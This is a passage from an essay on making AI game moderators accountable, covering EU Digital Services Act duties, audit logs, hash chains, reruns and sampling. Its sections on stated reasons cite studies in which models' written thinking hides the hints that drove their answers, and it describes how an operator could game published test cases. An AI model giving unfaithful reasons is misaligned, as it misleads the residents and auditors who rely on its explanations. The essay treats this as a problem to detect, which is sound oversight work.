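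Other cases fall in between. A player who advertises cheats in public chat has provided information, so the Act should cover a ban for doing so. An avatar's Nazi salute reaches the server as movement data, much like a player's aim, but it is more like a message because the company forbids it for what it communicates to the people watching.

Even if Article 17 covers cheating, it allows some secrecy. A statement of reasons has to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and an operator could argue that protecting its detector is one of those circumstances. But the statement also has to let the resident appeal effectively. b00lin's case was in Britain, so the Act didn't apply, but Activision's notice would probably have failed to meet these requirements in the EU because it named an offence without giving any facts.

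A banned player may have other rights too, since the Act leaves EU consumer and data protection law in place. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Whether losing a game account is significant enough probably depends on what the player loses with it.

### Which games and companies the Act covers

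The Act never mentions video games. A working group convened by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2025), with four of its ten members from the games industry, told regulators that gaming services are still hosting services under the Act. The group also said that multiplayer games in which players can share information publicly are "online platforms", which have more duties. Its later Tech Policy Press article, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules*, argues that the type and scale of a service's social features should matter more than whether its provider calls it a game.

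Several kinds of company have fewer duties or none:

- A studio that only develops a game and leaves the hosting to a publisher falls outside the main obligations, according to Chambers.
- A service that only transmits messages is a "mere conduit", and Articles 17, 20 and 21 don't apply to it. The law firm Michalsons puts multiplayer messaging in this category.
- A service isn't an online platform if sharing information with the public is only a minor and purely ancillary feature that can't work without the main service. Kennedys' *Caught in the net*, by another law firm, describes this exception as a way to avoid overregulation. A shooter's publisher could argue that chat is ancillary to the shooting.
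- Micro and small enterprises are exempt from some duties. In EU law, these have fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or total assets.

The European Commission's *Digital Services Act keeping us safe online* (2025) describes the exemption for small firms as if it covered the whole Act. The actual text is narrower, and a small company that hosts residents' content still has to explain its rulings:

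| Duty | Small firm that hosts content | Larger host, not an online platform | Larger online platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear terms (Article 14) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly report (Article 15) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal complaints (Article 20) | No | No | Yes |
| Outside dispute settlement (Article 21) | No | No | Yes |

A growing company gets another 12 months before the last two duties apply. If the Commission designates a service as a "very large" platform, it loses these exemptions whatever the size of its staff.

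Voice chat is harder to classify than text because of the conduit category. Anyone who joins a public Roblox server can see the messages there, but speech between four friends in a private party passes through the company's machines and reaches nobody else. A player muted for something said in the party may therefore have no right to a statement of reasons, even though they would if they had typed the same words in public.

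### What an "error rate" can mean

Article 15 comes close to requiring the number that companies have been reluctant to publish, but it doesn't say which error to measure. In the earlier example where 0.1% of players cheat, the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent players, and 52.6% of its bans are wrongful. A company could call either figure its error rate. The company might also leave anti-cheat out of its report, because the Act defines content moderation, like the duties above, in terms of information that users provide.

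Companies could instead estimate errors from reversals, which would produce yet another figure. In Roblox's 2023 report under California law, users won 2.3% of their appeals over chat, but those successful appeals came to only about 0.07% of the chat items Roblox had acted on. The second figure is so low mainly because few users appealed, and neither figure measures how often the filter was wrong.

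The Commission can prescribe templates for these reports. A useful template would require separate figures for recall, false positive rate and precision, based on blind checks of random samples. It would also separate chat from voice and warnings from bans, so that millions of correctly masked swear words couldn't hide a poor record on permanent bans.

### Regulators and Roblox

The Dutch consumer regulator, ACM, opened a formal investigation into Roblox on January 30, 2026. It supervises the company because Roblox's legal representative in the EU is based in the Netherlands. ACM had received reports about violent and explicit content, adults seeking contact with children, and designs that mislead users into buying things, and had then spent several months collecting information from Roblox. It expected the investigation to take about 12 months. The investigation could end with a binding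 instruction, a fine, periodic penalty payments or a finding that Roblox complies.

*The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets launches an investigation into Roblox* (Golunova, 2026) explains that the investigation rests on Article 28, which requires platforms open to children to protect their privacy, safety and security. The investigation doesn't focus on wrongful bans or appeals. Children's safety is a sensible priority, but if regulators press Roblox only about the harm it misses, Roblox has a reason to lower its moderation thresholds and block more harmless messages. Articles 14 and 20 exist partly to protect the people who send those messages.

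Roblox also came under the Commission's supervision on August 31, when it became the first game to be designated a very large online platform (Kleffmann, 2026, *European Commission Designates Roblox as Very Large Online Platform (DSA)*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Roblox had declared 46.6 million. The company has until January 2027 to meet additional duties, such as assessing and reducing the systemic risks that its service and algorithms create (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). If Roblox dropped below the threshold, it could lose the designation and these extra duties (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*), but Articles 14 to 21 would still apply.

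The European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach, according to the legal scholar Peers (2026). It has used this power against other kinds of company. Its *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, updated on November 6, 2026, shows fines of €120 million for X, €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress. The list shows no proceedings against Roblox, but Roblox had been designated only about two months earlier.

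A resident can complain to her national regulator herself or have an organisation do it for her. The regulator checks whether the company follows the Act, so it might not rule on her particular mute. Complaints would probably carry more weight if a players' association collected them, because 500 unexplained bans look like a policy rather than a mistake.

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Articles 17, 20 and 21. Fenwick says disputes over game bans have mostly stayed in support tickets and account appeals, and it advises studios to check whether their terms give them broad discretion to close accounts. VRChat's terms do. If VRChat closed an account over something the user posted, the Act would still entitle a resident of Lyon to a statement of reasons, but a resident of Chicago would have to rely on the contract.

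## Published rules and audit logs that residents can check

A statement of reasons, like the one EU law requires, gives a resident the administrator's account of a ruling but no way to check it. She can't tell whether the rule meant the same thing last month, whether the named model made the decision, or whether anyone has edited the record since. To check, she needs a public description of the rules the model actually applies and a log of its rulings that the administrator can't alter without being detected.

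### Five things to publish

When a model interprets the rules, the code of conduct is only part of the law. The operator would need to publish:

- the policy text, with the date of every change;
- the instructions that the model receives with each case;
- the model's version and settings, such as temperature;
- the threshold above which a score leads to a sanction;
- a set of decided test cases, each with the correct ruling and a sentence explaining it.

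*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. When an agency adopts an approved model, scoring rules, prompt and software, it would sign a list of their hashes (short fingerprints) and put the list in a public log. The agency couldn't later change the configuration and claim it had always been that way.

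*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes also recording who approved each change, on what grounds and with what exceptions. In its hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators need to know which version and prompt were live that day. In many companies this information is scattered across configuration files and emails. A game company investigating a wrongful ban could easily have the same problem.

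The test cases matter because a model can read one rule in several ways, as GPT-4 did in the elevator. Courts narrow the possible readings of a law by following earlier rulings, but Luxi He and colleagues found no equivalent in the usual methods for training AI on written principles. Decided cases could help narrow a model's readings. For a rule against threats, one case might allow a pirate to promise, in character, to feed a rival to the sharks. Another might rule that the same words are a threat when the same player sends them to the rival's private inbox after the game.

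### Has the law changed?

Suppose an operator has published 200 test cases and now replaces its model. It keeps the old and new versions available on a test page, and a players' association runs every case 20 times on each. Three of the results, all invented, are:

| Test case | Old model punishes | New model punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate threatens a rival in character | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Insult aimed at a named player | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
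| Sarcastic "well played" after a win | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The law on pirates has changed, although nobody has edited the policy. The majority also flips in the "well played" case, but that could easily be chance. Even when a model is evenly split, two sets of 20 runs differ by seven or more only about 4% of the time, so a difference of seven is a reasonable cut-off. A few of the 200 cases might still reach it by chance, and the association should rerun those before complaining.

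The law would then count as changed if the policy text changed or if the rulings on a test case shifted by more than chance would explain. Under Fuller's requirements, the operator would have to announce such a shift before it took effect, even if there were a good reason for it.

An operator could train its model to pass the published cases while its other rulings drift, so an outsider should hold a second, unpublished set. The operator could also put a better-behaved model on the test page than the one that judges residents. To catch this, the association could enter real cases from the log and check whether the test page's rulings regularly differ from the ones residents received.

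### One entry in the log

Suppose a shooter game permanently bans a player because a model classified her aim as superhuman. The invented log entry below adapts the core fields that Ojewale and colleagues suggest.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,211 |
| Time | May 12, 21:14:07 UTC |
| Account | A code that stands for the player |
| Evidence | Hash of the recording of match 90417, rounds 3–10 |
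| Rule cited | 4.2: no software that aims for the player |
| Model version | Aim detector 7.3 |
| Score | 0.97 (threshold 0.95) |
| Human review | None |
| Sanction | Permanent ban |
| Hash of the previous entry | 7c1e…a90b |
| Hash of this entry | e52f…03d4 |

The recording is too large and too private for the log, so the entry holds only its hash. If the operator later shows the player a recording, the player can compute its hash and check that it matches the one in the entry. The time and the rule number let her check that rule 4.2 existed when she played. The score shows how close the decision was, but it isn't a 97% probability of guilt, because that probability also depends on how common violations are.

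When a language model makes the ruling, the log entry should also identify the full text the model received, its random seed and settings, and everything it wrote before the verdict.

### Why someone else must hold a copy

Each entry's hash depends on the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

H is a standard function such as SHA-256, which gives a completely different result if even one character changes. Suppose the operator later changes "None" to "Yes" in entry 48,211 to pretend that a person reviewed the ban. The entry no longer matches its own hash. If the operator recalculates that hash, entry 48,212 still contains the old one, so the operator would have to recalculate every later entry as well.

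*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports 2,000 randomized trials of a log of this kind. The check flagged every entry that Nakrani altered, moved, inserted or deleted. This confirms that the software works, though the result already followed from the mathematics.

An operator with the only copy of the log can get around the check by recalculating the whole chain. Nakrani's software needs tens of microseconds per entry, so rebuilding a chain of a million entries at that speed would take no more than a couple of minutes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that only an outside reference point can expose a complete rewrite. Cutting off the end of a log is even easier. *PerceptFence* (2026) acknowledges that its own chain check accepts a log with its latest entries missing, and even an empty one.

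Someone other than the administrator therefore has to keep the latest hash and the number of entries. Both fit in one line, so the operator could post them publicly every hour and a players' association could save them. If the operator later produces a log that doesn't contain the saved hash at the right position, the operator has changed the log. The hash can't restore lost entries, so the association would also need to keep a copy of the log.

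Residents can't use an audit log to check a ruling that the operator never logged. The rules could require the operator to send each sanctioned resident a receipt with the number and hash of her log entry, so that a ban without a receipt would itself be a violation. Receipts don't help against shadow bans, because a resident who doesn't know she has been sanctioned won't ask for a receipt.

Hashes also can't show that a log entry was true when it was written, only that it hasn't changed since. In 2024, outsiders found a way to trigger Call of Duty's detector against innocent players. A hash chain would have preserved each false detection unchanged.

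Hashing the evidence as early as possible helps a little. Bicakci would hash each grant application as it arrives, before any software cleans it up, so that nobody could later give the model an altered version unnoticed. A game could send every player the recording when a match ends. But an early hash can't expose evidence that was already false when it was hashed, which can happen if someone planted it or if the administrator generates everything the resident sees.

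### Rerunning a ruling

A log also lets an investigator rerun a disputed case. To get exactly the same output, she needs the same model, type of hardware, prompt, seed and settings for choosing words, according to *EigenAI* (2026).

Even that isn't enough on an ordinary server, where rounding can change a model's answer at temperature 0. Willison, who writes about AI software, quotes an explanation from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the rounding. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the ruling a player gets could depend on how many other people are using it.

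The lab wrote software that removes this effect. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the software produced identical output in 1,000 runs of a small model but reduced the amount of work the server could do by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut the loss to about 34%. *Vosti* (2026) reports that several widely used systems now offer similar modes. An operator could limit the slowdown by using such a mode only for rulings with serious consequences, such as permanent bans, and not for every chat message.

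*DiFR* (2025) explains that a verifier can run the model once and compare the outputs exactly if everything is fixed, but many real services use a mix of hardware and software. The operator also has to keep retired models. EU law gives residents at least six months to complain, so deleting a model after three months would make many complaints impossible to check. An operator that rents its model from another company may not be able to promise to keep it available.

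In the game built by Huang and colleagues, replaying the logged changes from the beginning recovers any past state of the world without running the model again. A replay can therefore show when a sword disappeared. It can't show that the stated model proposed those changes, though an exact rerun of the model can.

### How many rulings to check

Residents can't review every ruling, but a fairly small random sample tells them a lot. Suppose 1% of an operator's bans are wrong. The chance that 300 randomly chosen bans are all correct is:

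0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

So if reviewers check 300 bans and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked:

| Bans checked, with no errors found | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The number of bans residents need to check hardly depends on the total, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. At ten minutes per case, ten volunteers could check 300 bans in a week of evenings, or 50 hours of work in all, and that is enough to expose a bad administrator. But residents can't realistically confirm that an administrator is nearly perfect. To confirm that it makes only one mistake in 100,000 rulings, they would have to check 300,000 cases, which would take 50,000 hours.

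One error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every mistake. If they notice only half, finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 2%.

Different kinds of ruling need separate samples. If most of the 300 sampled rulings are week-long mutes for English speakers, they show little about permanent bans or about rulings on Czech speakers. A sample of bans also can't show how much cheating or abuse the system missed.

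The administrator must not choose which of its rulings are reviewed. If 100 of its 1,000 bans are wrong, it can hand over 300 of the 900 correct ones and appear flawless. It also mustn't know in advance which rulings reviewers will check, or it could take special care with those. One solution is to publish the latest hash of the log, then select the entries using a number that nobody controls, such as the next national lottery draw. Anyone could repeat the selection and confirm that the reviewers received the right cases.

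### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

The log may contain the model's stated reasons word for word, but those reasons may have had little to do with the ruling. If so, residents would be checking a plausible explanation that doesn't show why the model ruled as it did.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often this happens in 12 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. He added misleading hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as an answer that the user supposedly favoured. When a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether its written thinking acknowledged the hint. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. For hints that invited the models to please the user, the overall rate was 53.9%, which is worrying for a judge that reads residents' appeals.

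A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the thinking and the answer diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer, and in over 90% of cases for three of the models. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment, but that may go too far, since an answer can omit the hint just by being short. The rates also depend on the method, as three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, Young reports. Still, the findings are a reason for a log to keep the thinking as well as the reasons sent to the resident.

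Other research is more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision in a similar case. This is close to what a resident needs, since she wants to know how the rule will apply to her next time. Their measure is:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

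If an observer predicts correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gain was between 11% and 37%. The models' own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger models.

However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five language models acting as observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Someone reading only the first decision would have found its reason acceptable.

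### Changing one fact at a time

The GPT-5.2 example also shows that an investigator can test for misleading reasons by changing a fact and seeing whether the ruling changes. Asking the model which fact would have made a difference doesn't work nearly as well. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models for the smallest change to a case that would reverse their decision. In an income-prediction task, the models' proposed changes reversed the decision only 36% of the time on average.

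Suppose a language model suspends a player and states that she threatened an opponent. The text it received also included a note that other players had reported her four times before. An investigator reruns the case 20 times in each of four versions, with these invented results:

| Version of the case | Suspended |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 |
| Without the threatening message | 17 of 20 |
| Without the note about earlier reports | 5 of 20 |
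| Without the name of the map | 18 of 20 |

The reports seem to have caused the suspension, and the threat made almost no difference. If the published rule doesn't allow suspensions for unverified reports, the ruling is wrong whatever its stated reason.

The investigator needs repeated runs because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues, a single output isn't good evidence about a system that varies between runs. She needs the version without the map name because any edit can disturb a model. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, found this when he tested models that rejected an option because its description lacked some fact. He added either the missing fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length, then asked again. In one group of three models, the relevant sentence changed the choice more often than the irrelevant one (an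 odds ratio of 3.57), but a second group showed no clear effect. His strongest result was that the irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when he added it to the rejected option than to one the model hadn't mentioned.

Changing only one fact can also miss a cause. If either the threat or the reports would have been enough for a suspension, removing just one doesn't change the decision, so both look irrelevant. The investigator should therefore also test some pairs of changes.

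An even simpler check is to compare a stated reason with the evidence, which requires no access to the model. In Rastogi's experiments, about 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the text given to the model contained the supposedly missing fact. Similarly, anyone with the evidence can check whether the message quoted in a ban notice exists.

The reason a model gives can also justify a ruling that something else caused. If a player did threaten someone and the published rule punishes threats with suspension, she has little to complain about in her own case. The hidden cause matters when the model does not suspend other players who made the same threat. Comparing similar cases in the log would show whether players are treated differently.

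### What only an auditor should see

A fully public log would show children's private messages and a list of everyone the administrator has accused. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal content as possible, restricting access and logging every time somebody looks. Storing hashes instead of messages helps, but a snooper can easily identify a short message by hashing thousands of likely insults until one matches. Adding a long, secret random string to each message before hashing it prevents this.

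The design in *aiAuthZ* also allows deletion. It stores personal data encrypted and outside the chain, so the operator can make old data unreadable and the chain can still be verified. Nobody can recheck the deleted evidence afterwards, so deletion should wait until the time for appeals has passed.

The other danger is helping cheats. If an operator published its aim detector, a cheat maker could run it at home and adjust his program until every score fell below the threshold. The same concern applies to grooming detectors. It is weaker for ordinary chat rules, because players can already probe a filter by typing, and someone who learns exactly where the line is and stays on the right side of it is obeying the rule. A reasonable division would be:

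| | Ordinary chat rules | Cheating and grooming |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Public | Public |
| Model instructions and threshold | Public | Auditor |
| Test cases | Mostly public | Auditor |
| Evidence in a case | The accused and the auditor | The auditor, and the accused where it is safe |
| Hashes of models and log entries | Public | Public |

The auditor would be an outsider who examines secret material in confidence and publishes only the results, such as the number of bans checked and the number found to be wrong. Bicakci's design could show the auditor that the model she examines is the one that judges residents. It uses a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read:

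1. The operator publishes the hashes of the approved model, instructions and software.
2. The processor measures what the sealed area has loaded and signs the result.
3. An outside verifier compares this with the published hashes.
4. The model decides the case inside the sealed area, which signs a record linking the input, the configuration and the output.

This would stop an operator from secretly substituting a different model. It doesn't show that the approved model is fair or accurate, and it requires trusting the chip's maker and assuming the hardware has no hidden flaws. Mathematical proofs that a computation was done correctly would avoid this, but Bicakci considers them far too slow for large language models at present. His own design is a proposal, without measurements of its speed or cost.

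Bicakci also warns of a conflict of interest if the agency that uses the model keeps the list of approved versions, and recommends an independent custodian. The auditor should be independent too, because an operator that can dismiss its auditor will probably end up with a lenient one. Residents or a regulator should appoint the auditor, even if the operator pays.

Residents would still have to trust the auditor, but the auditor would have no reason to defend the ban. b00lin, the Call of Duty player who offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement, would have accepted this arrangement. An auditor might have told him only whether the evidence supported his ban. He still wouldn't have known what triggered the detector, but he might have had an answer in weeks instead of 763 days.

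## Giving residents the power to overturn or replace an AI administrator

An audit can show that a ban was wrong, but the player stays banned until someone who can lift the ban does so. The table lists five overrides from weakest to strongest, with one workable choice of who holds each and what triggers it.

| Power | Holder | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a sanction during an appeal | Nobody, since it is automatic | A first appeal against a serious sanction |
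| Reverse a ruling | Reviewers whom the administrator doesn't choose | An appeal, or an error found in a random sample |
| Amend a rule | Residents, by vote | A petition, or many reversals under the same rule |
| Roll back the world | An elected council and an outside auditor, jointly | A fault that damages many residents' property |
| Replace the model | Residents, by a large majority | A failed accuracy test, or refusal to carry out reversals |

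Pausing a sanction during an appeal matters most when the sanction is short. If a seven-day mute takes eight days to review, the resident serves all of it even if she wins. Pauses are easy to misuse, because cheaters could appeal the day before a tournament and play through it. They should still be automatic, because the owner or a vote of residents would probably grant them to popular streamers and not to unpopular critics.

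Whether a decision is reversed depends on who reviews it. If 70% of residents belong to one guild, a random jury of five has a guild majority about 84% of the time, which puts a rival accused of insulting the guild at a disadvantage. Calling for volunteers could be worse, since a clique can sign up together. An owner who picks the reviewers can choose people who will spare the world's biggest spenders.

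An amendment affects even residents who have no dispute with anyone. A majority could bar newcomers from owning land, and a small group could win a vote that few people attend. Whoever drafts the options also has a lot of influence, as the Election Manager did among the Minecraft agents of *Project Sid*.

A rollback returns the whole world to an earlier saved state. If a fault duplicates some players' gold on Tuesday evening, going back to Tuesday noon removes the extra gold, but also everything other residents built or won that afternoon. A faction that lost a battle in those hours has a reason to vote for the rollback, and anyone who has already sold the gold for real money keeps the money. An owner could use a rollback to erase a protest, so the audit log has to be stored outside the world. If the world has an explicit state, correcting only the affected records is usually better.

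Replacing the model changes every later ruling. A majority could choose a model that favours it, and a banned celebrity's friends could force a vote in anger. These risks are a reason to allow a vote only after the model has failed a test. Owners already replace models whenever they like through updates, so residents would need a veto over new models as well as the power to remove old ones.

### The League of Legends Tribunal

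Riot Games let players judge one another in League of Legends, a game between two teams of five. The system, called the Tribunal, ran from 2011 to early 2014. Jeffrey Lin, who led Riot's work on player behavior, described it in several talks and posts.

A player went before the Tribunal only after many reports. According to *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015), Riot combined up to five of the reported matches into one anonymised case, with full chat logs and every player's results. About 100 to 150 experienced players decided each case by majority vote. Players found guilty could be banned for a week, for longer, or permanently.

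At first, Riot paid for votes. MMOHuts' *League of Legends introduces the Tribunal* says voters who sided with the majority earned Influence points, an in-game currency. That rewards voters for guessing how others will vote, and if most cases end in punishment, the easiest way to earn points is to vote "punish" without reading the case. Lin says in Cummings' *Q&A with Riot's Jeffrey Lin, Ph.D* (2013) that the number of voters fell by about 10% when Riot removed the payment for 30 days. It then rose by 99% after Riot began telling voters what their votes had achieved, such as how many toxic players they had helped remove. So unpaid residents may be willing to do much of this work if they can see that it matters.

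Riot has given very different figures for how well the players judged:

- In March 2013, Lin reported about 80% agreement between players and Riot's own team, with the team the more severe of the two, according to Cummings (2013), in *GDC*.
- The same month, Moobeat (2013), in *Reality of the Tribunal and Refocusing on Positive Player Behavior*, reprinted a post in which Lin described four weeks of one international Tribunal where staff had reviewed every case. They overturned two decisions.
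- In 2015, Lin put the agreement at 98%, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Video-Game Algorithm to Solve Online Abuse* (2015).
- In 2018, Riot Games' *Will Tribunal Return?* (2018) called the Tribunal "sometimes wildly inaccurate", especially while it was paying for successful penalties.

The 80% figure may include disagreements about the length of a ban. PCGamesN's *League of Legends tribunal study reveals 92.7% of summoners are punished* takes its figure from one player's count of the last 100,000 cases. If staff would have punished everyone the players did, plus some others, the two could have disagreed about guilt in at most 7.3% of such cases. But then punishing everybody would also have matched the staff at least 92.7% of the time, which would make the 98% figure less impressive. Lin defended the high punishment rate by saying that only about 0.7% of North American accounts had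 enough reports to qualify for a case.

Lin gave three reasons for closing the Tribunal, according to Kotaku Australia. Voters saw only bad behavior and became biased towards punishment, verdicts came too slowly to teach offenders anything, and the system worked only in English. The last reason is odd, since Lin had earlier mentioned Tribunals in many countries. Verdicts were indeed slow and could take up to a week.

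Riot trained models on the Tribunal's data, much as Valve did with the verdicts of Counter-Strike's Overwatch jurors. The system that replaced the Tribunal could respond within five minutes. According to Lin's figures, reported in MIT Technology Review, 50% of penalised players at first avoided another penalty for a time. This rose to 65% once Riot showed players the evidence against them, and to 92% with the faster system. Riot changed other things over those years, so speed may not explain the whole increase. Lin also claimed a false positive rate of 1 in 5,000, but it is unclear from the article whether this means 1 in 5,000 innocent players or 1 in 5,000 penalties.

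The players who voted in the Tribunal had no say in its closure. A player's forum post, yeulx's *@riot Tribunal* (2017), preserves the closure notice, in which Riot said it was putting the Tribunal in maintenance mode "temporarily". In 2015 Lin was still promising its return, but in 2018 the company said it wasn't coming back any time soon. Penalties have since become more severe. From March 4, 2026, players whose messages Riot's detection models identify as hate speech or violent threats lose access to the game as well as chat, according to Gamewave's *Les insultes et propos haineux seront passibles d'un bannissement du jeu* (2026).

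### A thousand Americans write a constitution

The Tribunal's voters applied Riot's rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write rules for a language model. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model compares possible answers against the principles in its constitution, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and training then favours the better ones. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they collected the principles:

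1. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who had at least heard of generative AI.
2. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything off topic.
3. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted.
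4. The researchers scored each statement for agreement across both groups and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution.
5. They merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained a model on the result.

The score multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

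Suppose group A has two-thirds of the participants and group B has the rest. If 95% of A and 30% of B support a statement, about 73% of all participants support it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so the statement fails. In a virtual world, this scoring method would stop the larger of two factions from writing rules against the smaller one.

It protects only the groups that the software finds, though. If disabled players are 5% of residents and otherwise vote like everyone else, the software won't give them a group, and the rest can outvote them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. In this case, the public's constitution did stress accessibility for disabled people more than Anthropic's did. It also put more weight on impartiality, and about half of its ideas matched Anthropic's.

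To measure the effect, the researchers trained a second model that differed only in using Anthropic's constitution:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Helpfulness, by human raters (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
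| Harmlessness, by human raters (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

The difference in helpfulness could easily be due to chance. The difference in harmlessness was only just statistically significant, with raters preferring Anthropic's version about 53% of the time. So public rules barely reduced the model's ability and seem to have made it less biased. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while Anthropic's declined to answer.

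Saffron Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measured whether the model obeyed the principles people had voted for. *C3AI* (2025) says that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any one principle. The experiment also left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict. Residents could therefore win a vote to amend a rule and see no change in the rulings. To check for this, they would need to run the same test cases before and after the amendment.

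OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political, sexual or graphic content and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some and rejected or postponed others, but it didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

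In both exercises, the public gave advice, but the company made the final decision. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that the 79-page constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 doesn't mention the 2023 experiment. He argues that publishing principles makes a company transparent but doesn't give it democratic authority. The experiment was a research project, and Anthropic had never promised to be bound by the result. But if residents' amendments are also non-binding, the residents don't have the power to amend.

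### Five thousand appeals a day

If an administrator makes 1,000,000 rulings a day and residents appeal 0.5% of them, there are 5,000 appeals a day. Reading each case once, at six minutes per case, would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks. The Tribunal's method would be infeasible because 100 voters per case would need 50,000 hours a day.

The workload also depends on residents' other powers. If an appeal automatically suspends any sanction, even guilty residents have a reason to file one. At an appeal rate of 5%, the work would grow to 5,000 hours. The table therefore limits automatic suspension to serious sanctions. It should also exclude cases such as suspected grooming, where letting the accused back in could endanger a child.

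Most of the saving has to come from treating similar appeals together. The operator could sort appeals by the rule, the model version and the phrase or signal that triggered the sanction. One possible division, with invented numbers, is:

| Work | Cases read | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent bans, with three reviewers each | 400 | 120 |
| Thirty groups of about 120 similar appeals, with 20 read from each | 600 | 60 |
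| Appeals that fit no group | 1,000 | 100 |
| Random sample of rulings that nobody appealed | 300 | 30 |
| Total | 2,300 | 310 |

This takes less time than reading everything once and still gives every permanent ban three readings. The last row is included because appeals come only from people who know they have been sanctioned and think complaining is worthwhile. Children, newcomers and people who don't speak the operator's main language may rarely appeal.

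Deciding similar cases as a group can get some of them wrong. If reviewers read 20 of 120 similar cases and find that all 20 sanctions were wrong, as many as 15 of the 120 could still be right. Lifting all 120 would still be sensible, since a few offenders escaping a mute does little harm. If all 20 were right, up to 15 of the remaining people could be innocent, so anyone refused as part of a group should be able to ask reviewers to read their own case.

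Some evidence suggests that software can pick out the easy cases. Blackburn and Kwak (2014), in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, trained a classifier on reports against 1.46 million players and the Tribunal's verdicts. It was good at detecting cases decided by overwhelming majorities and at predicting their verdicts. Like repeated runs, such a model could help an operator find the close cases, as long as reviewers still sampled the easy ones.

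Deciding an appeal saves more work if the model applies the ruling to later cases. Suppose reviewers rule that "I'll bury you", typed before a race, is banter. The operator adds the case to the model's instructions, checks that the model now judges similar messages correctly, and reverses earlier penalties for the same thing. If the phrase had been producing 200 appeals a day, at six minutes each, this saves 20 hours of work a day.

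The model may generalize wrongly from the case, for example by also excusing the same words in a private message to a player the sender has been stalking. Past examples can also make a model worse overall, as some did in the Bluesky tests. A reviewer's mistake would affect everyone. A second panel should therefore confirm a decision before it binds the model, and the operator should rerun the public test cases afterwards.

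### Reviewers who agree with the machine

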